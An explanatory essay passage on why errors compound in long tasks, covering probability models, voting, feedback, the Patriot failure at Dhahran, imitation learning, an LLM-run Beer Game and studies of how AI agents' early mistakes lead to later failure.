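The paper's case rests on two models, Qwen3 30B on long tasks and Mistral Nemo on medium ones. Qwen3 30B scored 22% on long tasks against a predicted 33%, but 34% on very long tasks against a predicted 11%. Mistral Nemo also ends up above its prediction. Doubling is also a cautious assumption, because human time more than doubles from one group to the next, and more steps would lower the geometric prediction further.

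Khanal and colleagues attribute the supposedly fast decay to errors that make later errors more likely. Such errors matter in other ways, but they can't speed up the decay in the pⁿ model, where a run has already failed at its first error. Success would fall faster than geometrically if the risk of the *first* error were higher in longer tasks, as in Zhao's experiment. This may also have happened in Khanal and colleagues' tests, where the share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before the first subtask was complete rose from 1% on short tasks to 25% on very long ones.

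Much of the flattening probably comes from measuring task length in human time. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight actions from an agent, while programming tasks that take a person as long need 15 to 25. On a score that gives partial credit, programming fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

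### Splitting a task and voting on each step

Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct result of step 24. The error rate returned to that of a short task. Splitting a long task can therefore keep each step easy, but every piece needs a correct starting point, and errors still multiply across the pieces.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) combined splitting with voting. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. At one error per 1,000 moves, the chance of getting them all right is less than one in 10⁴⁵⁵.

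Each call to the language model made a single move. The prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returned its move and the new position. The system repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other, then went on to the next move.

A simple argument shows how strongly this suppresses errors. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes agree on the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Any sequence of votes that the right answer wins contains k more right votes than wrong ones. Swap right and wrong throughout, and the result is a sequence that the wrong answer wins. The original sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image, so the right answer wins with probability

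1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.999, a lead of two votes would solve the whole puzzle 35% of the time, and a lead of three would solve it 99.9% of the time. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per step.

Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three votes with gpt-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model, and the system solved the puzzle without an error. They had to split the task finely to keep the cost down. When one call handles many moves, two answers rarely match in full, so the votes are spread across many different answers. At p = 0.99, giving each call 1,000 moves instead of one would multiply the expected cost by about 23,000.

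The formula also assumes that errors are independent. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 random moves, and no move went wrong both times. In the full run, however, the model got some moves wrong repeatedly, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. The system discarded very long or badly formatted answers because these often came from confused reasoning. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

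The method suits tasks that can be divided into small steps in advance, where a short description of the current state is enough to take the next step and it is easy to tell whether two answers agree. Applying a fixed procedure to a long ledger might qualify. Finding the cause of an unfamiliar software fault usually doesn't, because each attempted repair determines what to do next. METR describes its typical multi-hour task in similar terms, and it excludes work that can be trivially split into independent pieces.

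Voting also requires the right answer to be the most likely one. If a model chooses correctly 40% of the time and otherwise makes the same mistake, voting until one answer leads by three reduces its success rate to 23%. Voting, like redundancy through identical copies, cannot correct a shared fault. The tasks that GPT-5 failed every time suggest that agents have many repeatable weaknesses of this kind, although those results are for whole tasks, and splitting tasks into smaller steps might avoid some of these weaknesses.

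### LeCun's argument that errors must compound

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, used the pⁿ model in 2023 talks to argue that language models have a basic flaw. A language model writes one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. He concluded that this exponential decline cannot be fixed without a major redesign of the models.

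The algebra is right, but the conclusion holds only if e stays constant and every error is final, and critics dispute both assumptions. Most tokens carry little risk because many wordings are equally good, so the relevant n is the number of real decisions, not tokens. The error rate can also fall as models improve. At e = 1%, only about one in 23,000 answers of 1,000 tokens would be correct, and current models do far better than that. METR's 50% horizon rose from 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 about a year later. If Ord's constant hazard were true, the risk per minute of human work would have fallen about twelvefold.

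A model can notice and correct a wrong line in its reasoning. Kwa and colleagues compared transcripts of failed runs and found that newer agents adapted to mistakes much more often than GPT-4, which tended to repeat failed actions. Meyerson and colleagues got a million correct steps in a row from an ordinary language model by changing only the system around it. The model still wrote token by token, which is the flaw LeCun alleged, although he could call the surrounding system a redesign.

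His argument still holds for errors that go uncorrected. If such errors occur at a fixed rate, a long enough run will almost certainly fail, and a lower rate only delays the failure. The argument applies most clearly to mistakes the system cannot recognise, such as the renamed agent's belief that it had already asked the right colleague.

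## How feedback shrinks or enlarges a deviation

Many deviations have a size that the system's next actions can change. A delivery robot ten centimetres off its path may steer back, stay ten centimetres off, or steer further away because its camera now shows the wrong kerb. The model of independent errors leaves out these changes because it treats a run as lost at its first mistake.

### A simple model of feedback

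Let x(t) be the deviation at step t, and let w be a small error that each step adds. The simplest model of feedback is

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + w

The factor a is how much of the existing deviation carries over to the next step. If the robot corrects a tenth of its offset at every step, a is 0.9. If it cannot sense the offset, a is 1. If being in the wrong place leads it further astray, a is above 1.

If the deviation starts at zero and w is constant, the deviation after n steps is w(1 − aⁿ)/(1 − a), or n·w when a = 1. The middle columns of the table use w = 1. In the last column, w is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each figure is the standard deviation of the resulting deviation.

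| a | Constant error, 10 steps | Constant error, 100 steps | Random errors, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 1.05 | 12.6 | 2,610 | 411 |

With a = 0.9, the deviation levels off near 10, where correcting a tenth of it removes as much as each step adds. With a = 1 it grows steadily, and with a = 1.05 it doubles about every 14 steps once it is large. The largest deviation is only about twice the smallest after ten steps but 261 times the smallest after 100, so a short test could easily miss the difference.

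Random errors partly cancel, so at a = 1 their total grows with the square root of time. After 10,000 steps, random errors of typical size 1 produce a typical deviation of 100, while a constant bias of 1 per step produces 10,000. When a is above 1, the earliest errors count most because they have had the longest time to grow, so small differences in the first few steps can leave two runs of the same system far apart.

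When a is above 1, the deviation keeps growing even if each step is made more accurate. With a = 1.05, cutting w to a tenth delays the deviation from reaching 2,610 by only 47 steps. Lowering a below 1 limits how large the deviation can get. This correction can come from the system's own decisions or from a separate supervisory controller.

Real systems are rarely this simple. For instance, a robot may correct small offsets well but lose sight of the road after a large one, so a depends on x.

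### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot missile battery protecting the Dhahran air base did not fire at it. The US General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, traced the failure to a rounding error in the battery's computer.

GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains that the computer counted time in tenths of a second from the moment it started. This count was an exact whole number. To predict where a missile would be, the software had to convert the count into seconds, but the computer's registers held only 24 bits, and one tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992) confirmed that the software multiplied the count by a shortened value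 of one tenth that was slightly too small.

Each tick of the clock therefore lost about a ten-millionth of a second. Over 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the losses added up to about a third of a second.

After first detecting a missile, the radar searched for it again only within a limited area called the range gate. The software calculated this area from the missile's speed and the time of the last detection, so an error in the time moved the gate away from the missile.

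| Hours since start | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Israeli data showed that the Patriot's range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours of operation. The system could no longer track a Scud once the shift reached 50%, which would happen after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

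This is accumulation with a = 1 and a constant bias. The system never compared the converted time with a correct one, so none of the error went away. If each tick's error had been equally likely to be positive or negative, most of the errors would have cancelled, and the typical shift after 100 hours would have been about 36 centimetres.

The clock's rounding error need not have affected tracking, which depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both times are too small by the same fraction, the difference between them is almost exact. But according to Skeel, programmers had added a more accurate conversion routine to help the Patriot deal with fast missiles, and had not used it everywhere it was needed. The software was subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the rounding error no longer cancelled and became dangerous.

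The Patriot's designers had expected it to defend against aircraft and to stay in one place for only a few hours. Restarting it took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, which removed the accumulated error. The Army received the Israeli data on 11 February and released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" but did not say how long was too long, because officials assumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack.

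GAO found that with this clock error the Patriot battery could not track the Scud. Even with an accurate clock, the battery might not have protected the barracks, since Skeel also mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

### Why an imitator leaves its expert's path

The Patriot's rounding error was the same on every tick, no matter how far the range gate had already moved. In a controller that learns by imitation, a deviation can also make the next decision worse.

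The simplest kind of imitation learning, behaviour cloning, trains a controller on recordings of what an expert did in each situation. If the expert is a skilled player of a racing game, the recordings mostly show the middle of the track, because that is where skilled players drive. The controller copies the player well but eventually makes a small mistake and ends up near the edge. Its training included few or no examples from there, so its next action is more likely to be wrong, which may take it somewhere even less familiar. Most statistical learning theory assumes that a system encounters the same mix of situations in use as in training, but here the controller's own actions change the mix.

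Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much this can cost. Let ε be the controller's chance of a wrong action in the situations the expert visits, let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. If J is the expected total cost of a run, then

J(controller) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The chance that the controller leaves the expert's path at some point is at most T·ε. After that, it can lose at most 1 on each remaining step, or T in total. Multiplying the two gives T²ε, so doubling the length of a task quadruples the bound. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound on the extra loss is 10. If each mistake caused a loss only on the step where it happened, the bound would be 0.1.

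Some problems do get this bad. Suppose a program gives a series of yes-or-no answers, each based on the one before, and a mistake flips every later answer until another mistake flips them back. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote a formula that fits this case. With the same ε and T, it gives an average of 4.7 wrong answers, about half the bound.

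### DAgger

The same paper introduced a remedy called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The first round is ordinary behaviour cloning. The trained controller then drives, and the expert states what it would have done in each situation the controller got into. The trainers add these answers to the earlier recordings, train a new controller on all of them, and repeat. The training data therefore comes to include the situations that the controller's own mistakes lead to.

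The bound for DAgger, leaving out a small constant, is

J(controller) ≤ J(expert) + u·T·ε

Here ε is the error rate in the situations that the controllers themselves reach during training. The new quantity, u, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small and the cost grows only in proportion to T. If a single mistake can spoil the rest of the run, u can be as large as T, and the bound is quadratic again. DAgger can teach a controller to steer back from the edge of a track, but such training helps little after an agent has deleted the only copy of a file.

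Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. With behaviour cloning, more laps by the human expert did not reduce falls, because the laps were all very similar. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training.

In Super Mario Bros., controllers cloned from an expert planning program often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its recordings never showed how to get away from one. Controllers trained with DAgger eventually learned to do so.

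The gain was much smaller in a third test, in which the program read handwritten words one letter at a time. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. The program's previous guess was only a small part of its input, so a mistake had little effect on its next guess.

DAgger needs an expert to answer questions throughout training, and it requires letting a partly trained controller act. This is easy in a video game but expensive or dangerous on a road.

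### When recordings alone are enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the quadratic bound is often too pessimistic. They consider whole runs instead of single steps. Until the imitator first departs from the expert's choices, both pass through the same situations, so the chance that a run contains a departure is the same whichever of them is in control. The expected loss is at most this chance multiplied by the largest possible loss in a run.

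Behaviour cloning can keep this chance small if it uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to the action the expert took. Developers use the same loss to train language models to predict text. With n recorded runs, the bound on the chance of departure shrinks in proportion to 1/n, however long the runs are. The expected loss of reward then grows only in proportion to the run length T if every step carries a reward, and does not grow with T if the total reward is fixed.

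This result assumes that the model can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, that it uses the same parameters at every step, and that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. If the expert's choices vary, or if each step has its own parameters, the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of T when every step carries a reward. Human experts do vary, so the result is less reassuring for models that imitate people. Under the same assumptions, Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method can do better in general, although they expect interaction to help in many practical cases.

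The experiments mostly agree with the theory. The gap between imitator and expert did not grow with the length of the run for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game, but it did for a task that involved closing brackets in the right order, where longer strings require more complex behaviour.

The first assumption fails when, for example, a robot has different joints or cameras from its human teacher. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) argues that such a robot has to interact with its environment to find out which of its unavoidable mistakes compound.

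### Exponential growth in a stable system

The outlook can be much worse when actions are continuous, such as steering angles or motor forces. A controller can get very close to the expert's steering angle but will almost never match it exactly. If only an exact match counts as agreement, the controller departs from the expert at once, so the argument about whole runs no longer gives a useful bound.

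Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that an imitator's small errors can grow exponentially even in stable systems, where the effect of any disturbance soon dies away if the system is left alone or the expert is in control. For some of these systems, the imitator's error in use, relative to the error achievable on the expert's recordings, grows at least as fast as 1.05^T, where T is the number of steps, until it reaches a ceiling. Over 100 steps, 1.05^T is a factor of 131.

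The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert's behaviour stabilises its own system but would destabilise the other, and the recordings are not enough to tell the two systems apart. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate either expert. A controller that imitates well therefore has feedback with *a* above 1 in at least one of them. In a simulation of such a system, applying random forces or no force gave larger errors at first, but these did not build up. Both did better in the end than every learned controller.

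The theorem applies if the learner does not know how the system responds to its actions and cannot practise. The learned controller must also respond smoothly to the current state alone, and any randomness in its actions must be the same in every state. Relaxing these limits on the controller can avoid the problem. In the simulation, controllers did better when they carried out four or eight actions in a row before checking the state again. Checking less often can help here because the controller's own reactions make the deviation grow.

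Simchowitz and colleagues also show that ordinary behaviour cloning works if the expert's recordings cover a sufficiently wide range of situations. But if the system may be unstable when left alone, no method that learns only from recordings can rule out errors growing exponentially. All these lower bounds are for worst cases. For example, Foster and colleagues' walking figure also had continuous actions, but its errors did not grow.

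### A supply chain run by language models

*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) studies feedback among several agents using the Beer Game, a management exercise from the 1960s in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much beer to order or produce. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the delivery takes two more. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case owed to a customer costs $1.00. Only the retailer sees what the final customers buy.

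Delays like these can make a sensible correction overshoot by more each time. Suppose a shop is one case of beer short and each week orders its normal sales plus the whole current shortage, ignoring beer already on its way. With a three-week delay, it orders the missing case three times before the first one arrives. The shortage of one becomes a surplus of two, then a shortage of four, then a surplus of seven, all within 14 weeks. If the shop counted the beer on its way, it would order the missing case only once.

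In the study, a language model played each role, and the models did not communicate with each other. Each set-up was run for 30 games of 25 weeks with identical customer demand, instructions and rules, so games within a set-up differed only because of randomness in the models' answers.

| Model in all four roles | Average total cost | Standard deviation, as share of average | Most expensive game |
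|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 45% | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 52% | 8,912 |

With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders barely differed between games. The differences were larger for the wholesaler and larger still for the distributor and the factory, and they grew from week to week. A slightly larger order in one week changes the stock, backlog and deliveries that the agents see in later weeks, so their later orders differ. The differences remained even when customers bought exactly four cases every week.

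Long and colleagues call this the agent bullwhip, after the bullwhip effect, the long-known tendency of orders to swing more widely further up a supply chain. They also analyse a simplified chain in which each company orders according to a forecast. From each company to its supplier, the variance of orders grows by a factor of at least

Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

where θ is the number of weeks of expected demand the company aims to cover and λ is the weight its forecast gives to the latest order. With θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, Γ is 2.6. Over the three links from retailer to factory, this makes random variation in the retailer's orders at least four times as large, measured by its standard deviation. The model is only an illustration, and the paper does not claim that language models follow such a rule.

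The researchers tried voting, in which Qwen-3 4B answered each question 10 or 100 times and they used the most common order, but the games still differed widely. They conclude that the model lacks a stable ordering policy, since it overreacts to backlogs and neglects beer already on its way. This can't be the whole explanation, because a consistently bad policy would produce the same bad game 30 times. Some randomness must have survived the vote, and the feedback then enlarged it. Voting reduces w in the recursion but leaves a unchanged.

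Two other measures did work with Qwen-3 4B. One was a budget that limited each agent's spending. It cut the average cost by 22% and the cost of the most expensive game by 45%, and it reduced the variation between games from 26% to 12% of the average. The budget stops an agent from overreacting with a huge order, but it does not improve the agents' decisions.

The other was further training by reinforcement learning, in which the model played many simulated games and learned from those that cost less. The four roles shared one model during this training, but each agent still saw only its own situation when it played. The average cost fell to 952, the variation to 13% and the most expensive game to 1,353.

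Training a separate model for each role on that role's own costs gave worse results than no training. Long and colleagues attribute this partly to the narrow objective. But they report that the successful shared model was also rewarded for each role's own costs, so the benefit probably came from learning from all four roles at once.

The training results come from one small model in one game, and the most expensive of 30 runs is a rough measure of rare disasters. Human players are no steadier, however. The average total cost for six teams of students more than doubled in the last five weeks, from about 2,900 after week 20 to 6,200 after week 25. Their final costs ranged from 1,583 to 14,755. The researchers excluded a seventh team as an anomaly after its costs reached 79,879.

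## How an AI agent's earlier mistakes affect its later steps

In the Beer Game, agents that ordered too much had surplus stock weeks later. An AI agent's mistakes can also affect it sooner, because it reads what it has already written before deciding what to do next.

### How an agent's output becomes its input

A language model keeps no memory of earlier calls. At each step, the surrounding software sends it a text called the context, which usually contains the instructions and a record of the run so far, including what the model wrote, which tools it called and what they returned. If the model writes something wrong at step 5, that error is therefore part of its input at step 6, and often still is at step 60.

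Many agents save notes or summaries that outlast a single context. A careless summary can change the meaning of the original, for example by turning "not checked" into "verified". Agents also change files, databases and accounts, and later read the altered contents as facts about the world. Clearing the context does not undo those changes.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how intermediate tables, partial code edits and stored guesses carry an agent's mistakes into later steps. If an agent fails to exclude refunds from a sales table, every chart it draws from that table will be wrong, but the charts will be consistent with each other. Wang and colleagues found that agents had kept and reused a wrong state in 74 of the 95 failed runs they examined.

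An agent that builds on an incorrect table carries the old mistake into its later steps. Seeing old mistakes may also make a model more likely to make new ones.

### The running-sum experiment

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how a model's earlier mistakes affect its later steps, using a task that needs no planning. The model received a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each five-letter word in a set. At each turn it received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. It had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

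Most of the seven models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so wrong totals carried over from earlier turns could not explain the fall.

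A model's accuracy may fall over a long task because its context grows or because that context contains its earlier mistakes. To separate the two explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an entirely correct history, the largest models were still nearly perfect. Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models handled long contexts better but were no more resistant to errors in them.

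This is good causal evidence because the researchers set the number of errors in each history. They suggest the effect occurs because language models learn to continue text in the most likely way, and a history full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking a model without this training to reason step by step was not enough to remove the effect. The training may have made the models less likely to continue a pattern of wrong answers, or they may have benefited because the software deleted their reasoning from earlier turns.

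Showing an ordinary model only its most recent turns also helped. That works for a running sum, because the model needs only the latest total, but an agent halfway through a software repair may need something it read 50 steps ago.

The task is artificial. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed annotated failures from more realistic tests and judged that something similar happened in about 20% of those on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These judgements relied on written descriptions of the failures, so the figures are much weaker evidence than the experiment.

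### Tests on reasoning models

Reasoning does not protect models from every kind of earlier mistake. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models 60 problems from four mathematics competitions, either alone or with an incorrect solution that the models had to check first. They chose problems that strong open models solved only some of the time. The table shows averages across the four competitions, weighted equally.

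| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.8% | 94.0% | −1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 86.0% | 83.1% | −2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.7% | 46.8% | −13.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52.1% | 36.2% | −15.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.7% | 17.5% | −33.1 |

Seeing a wrong draft only slightly lowered the scores of the two strongest models, but it greatly lowered Qwen3-32B's, even though reasoning had protected Qwen3 models in the running-sum task. One likely reason for the difference between the tasks is that the running-sum history contained only bare answers, while these drafts contained whole lines of argument that a model could follow. Cheng and colleagues compared the structure of solutions to a number puzzle and found that models' attempts resembled the wrong draft more when they had seen it than when they had not. Telling a model that the draft was wrong did not restore its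 score.

The drafts came from a few strong open models, so the model was usually given another model's mistake. But GPT-OSS-20B also got worse when it repeatedly revised its own solutions, while voting among its independent attempts improved its accuracy.

There is also some evidence from later models. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compares how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved spatial puzzles with and without wrong answers in its earlier turns. The correlation between the two success rates was only 0.52, so the model could fail a puzzle after wrong answers even if it normally solved it. The correlation does not measure how far the model's accuracy fell.

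Models also often reach the right answer despite an earlier error. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers inserted a mistake into a model's reasoning and let the model continue. It bypassed the mistake and still reached the right answer in 45% of cases, corrected the mistake in 27%, and reached a wrong answer because of it in 28%. A simpler, rule-based count put that last share at 43%, so the result depends quite heavily on how one classifies the answers.

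A record of failure can even help an agent. *LEAF* (2026) tested robot-controlling models on tasks where they had to find out why an attempt had failed and try again.

| Model | One attempt | Retries without memory | Retries with the record of earlier attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 45% | 62% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 58% | 79% |

Sonnet 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained less from the record, 12.7 and 10.8 points respectively. In tasks with a single hidden cause of failure, the agent succeeded only with the record in 20% of paired runs and only without it in 1%.

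This is nearly the opposite of self-conditioning, for at least two possible reasons. The models are newer, and a robot that drops a cup gets evidence about what went wrong, whereas nothing in the running-sum history marked any total as wrong. None of these experiments separates these explanations. Still, deleting an agent's history after every mistake would probably be a bad general rule, because it would also delete what the agent could learn from the mistake.

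### Runs that leave the usual path

In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) looked for the effects of earlier deviations in ordinary agent runs. The data came from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using tools such as email, calendars and databases. Of 2,286 model-task pairs, 286 always succeeded, 1,485 always failed, and 515 had mixed results. Comparing successful and failed runs within a mixed pair rules out differences in the model's general ability or the task's difficulty as explanations for the outcome.

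For each task, Lee defined a canonical path as the unordered set of tools that each appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other model families. A run's adherence is the number of tools it shares with this set, divided by the number of distinct tools in the run and the set combined. If the set has three tools and a run used two of them plus two others, the run's adherence is 2/5, or 0.4.

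In the 488 mixed pairs with enough data, adherence averaged 0.06 higher in successful runs than in failed ones, and the gap appeared late.

| Share of run completed | Adherence gap between successful and failed runs |
|---|---|
| 10% | −0.002 |
| 25% | 0.011 |
| 50% | 0.012 |
| 75% | 0.015 |
| 100% | 0.039 |

This analysis used 454 pairs, so its final gap differs from the main result. The gap is statistically distinguishable from zero only from the 75% mark onward. Lee concludes that failure comes from gradual drift rather than one early mistake.

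After an agent called a tool outside the canonical set, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too, compared with a baseline rate of 18.1%. Lee interprets this to mean that each deviation makes the next more likely.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, found an even stronger pattern in steps that people had labelled right or wrong. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong. This ratio may be inflated because it does not adjust for differences between runs, and bad runs on hard tasks contain many wrong steps anyway.

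### Whether leaving the path causes failure

Lee claims that leaving the path causes failure, reasoning that two runs of the same model on the same task differ only by chance. But a single chance event can cause both the departure from the path and the failure. For example, if a model happens to misread a file, the misreading can ruin the result and also lead the model to try unusual tools. Lee acknowledges that the data cannot rule out such a hidden common cause.

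The late steps may also reflect the failure itself. In Lee's example, the canonical set had one tool for fetching data, one for writing a file and one for declaring the task finished. Two runs began with the same five steps. One finished at the sixth, while the other began fetching web pages, made 32 further calls outside the set and never wrote the file. The second run's adherence was low partly because it never called the file-writing tool, which was also why it failed. Similarly, more than half of the average gap appears in the last quarter of the run, when successful runs are completing their work. The example also looks more like a single wrong turn than gradual drift.

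The clustering also has harmless explanations. An agent that opens a web browser will probably click on something next, and both calls may be outside the canonical set. The rise was nearly as large in successful runs (20.7 points) as in failed ones (24.7 points), so much of it was evidently harmless.

Lee also estimates that if a monitor restarted the third of runs with the lowest adherence at the 75% mark, their success rate would rise by 8.8 points, from 44.9% to 53.7%. Nobody ran these restarts. The estimate assumes that each restarted run would match the adherence of successful runs, and that this higher adherence would bring the higher chance of success associated with it.

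An ordinary fresh attempt would probably gain less. Of the mixed pairs, 267 succeeded once in three runs and 248 succeeded twice, an average success rate of 49.4%. At that rate, restarting would add about 4.5 points but discard three quarters of a run. An operator also would not know in advance which tasks had mixed results, and would waste restarts on tasks the model always fails.

### Early errors with late symptoms

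Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict Lee in *Failure as a Process*. They examined 1,794 runs by coding agents, covering seven models, three kinds of surrounding software and 89 tasks. An AI model drafted notes on each run, and people checked the notes and decided every label. For each of the 1,184 failed runs, they marked the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble.

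The median failed run had 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, the point of no return at about step 12, and the first visible sign at about step 16. In half of the failed runs, at most one step separated the decisive error from the point of no return.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside an existing code repository. At step 2, its command to move into the repository failed without an error message, so the agent assumed the command had worked and built the whole site in the wrong folder. It discovered the problem only at step 23, when it tried to save its work and the version-control program returned an error because there was no repository there.

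In 58% of failed runs, the agent's decisive error was to misuse or ignore information it already had, most often by acting on an unchecked assumption. Only 33% of failures came from a lack of knowledge or skill.

These timings depend on hindsight. The annotators knew that each run had failed and looked for the error responsible, so they were bound to find one, even though a different choice at step 7 might have led to the same failure.

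The disagreement with Lee comes partly from the studies measuring different things. GPT-5's mistake about which folder it was in would not show up in a list of tool names, because an agent uses the same command line in the right folder and the wrong one. A problem appears in that list only once the agent starts to behave unusually. Zhao and colleagues place the first visible sign at about step 16 of 27, which fits reasonably well with Lee's late gap.

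### Re-running agents from points in failed runs

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, ran an experiment to find when runs go wrong. They took 47 failed runs by a coding agent on tasks it solved in two to six of eight attempts. They restored the files and context from many points in each run, let the agent continue several times from each point, and counted how often it succeeded, using 15,576 continuations in total. A fall in the success rate between two points means that the agent's actions between them made success less likely.

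In 17 of the 47 runs, at least half of the total loss in the chance of success happened in one drop. In the other 30, the chance of success fell over several smaller drops. The largest drop came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. Results for a second, weaker agent were very similar, with 20 runs of the first kind and 40 of the second.

Most of these failures built up over several steps, as Lee argues, but the largest drop in the chance of success usually came early, as Zhao and colleagues found. The steps responsible often looked harmless. In one run, the agent searched for a piece of code and settled on the wrong part of the program. Of 32 continuations started before that search, 9 succeeded, but none of those started after it did.

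In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop came at or before the agent's first edit to the code. In most of those runs the agent had not yet changed the program, so its mistake must have affected later steps mainly through the context, as a wrong idea about the problem.

The experiment also casts doubt on labels that people or models assign by reading a run. Four AI judges marked what they thought was the first mistake in each run. Shen and colleagues tested 95 of the marked steps, and at 64 of them the agent's chance of success did not fall. A human annotator did only slightly better, as the chance of success did not fall at 5 of 10 steps. This is a reason to treat the step numbers reported by Zhao and colleagues as approximate. It does not directly refute them, because Zhao and colleagues used different instructions and had two people label every failed run.

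Shen and colleagues also restarted 30 runs at the point where starting again looked better than continuing, which came after seven steps on average. Fresh runs with the remaining step budget succeeded 39% of the time, against 26% for continuing. This gain is larger than Lee's estimate and was measured in actual runs. But finding the right restart points took hundreds of continuations per failed run, so operators can't yet use this method.

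### A model with recovery

In the pⁿ model, the first error is final. Wang and colleagues use a slightly richer model, in which a run can be correct, contaminated or failed. At each step, a correct run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run returns to the correct state with probability r, the recovery rate, or fails for good with probability b at each step. Otherwise it stays contaminated.

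Let C be the expected number of steps to failure from the correct state, and X the number from the contaminated state. A correct run lasts 1/q steps on average before an error, so

C = 1/q + X

From the contaminated state, the run takes one step and then recovers, fails or stays where it is:

X = 1 + r·C + (1 − r − b)·X

Solving the two equations gives

C = (r + b)/(qb) + 1/b

The share of errors from which the agent recovers is r/(r + b). The table uses q = 0.01 and b = 0.05.

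| Recovery rate r | Share of errors recovered | Expected steps to failure | Chance of not having failed after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 120 | 46% |
| 0.05 | 50% | 220 | 65% |
| 0.15 | 75% | 420 | 79% |
| 0.45 | 90% | 1,020 | 91% |

The agent makes errors at the same rate in every row. Recovering from half of them would raise the expected run from 120 steps to 220, the same gain as halving the error rate. The benefit grows as recovery improves, because the length of the run depends on the share of errors the agent doesn't recover from. Raising recovery from 90% to 95% would halve that share and roughly double the expected run, to 2,020 steps.

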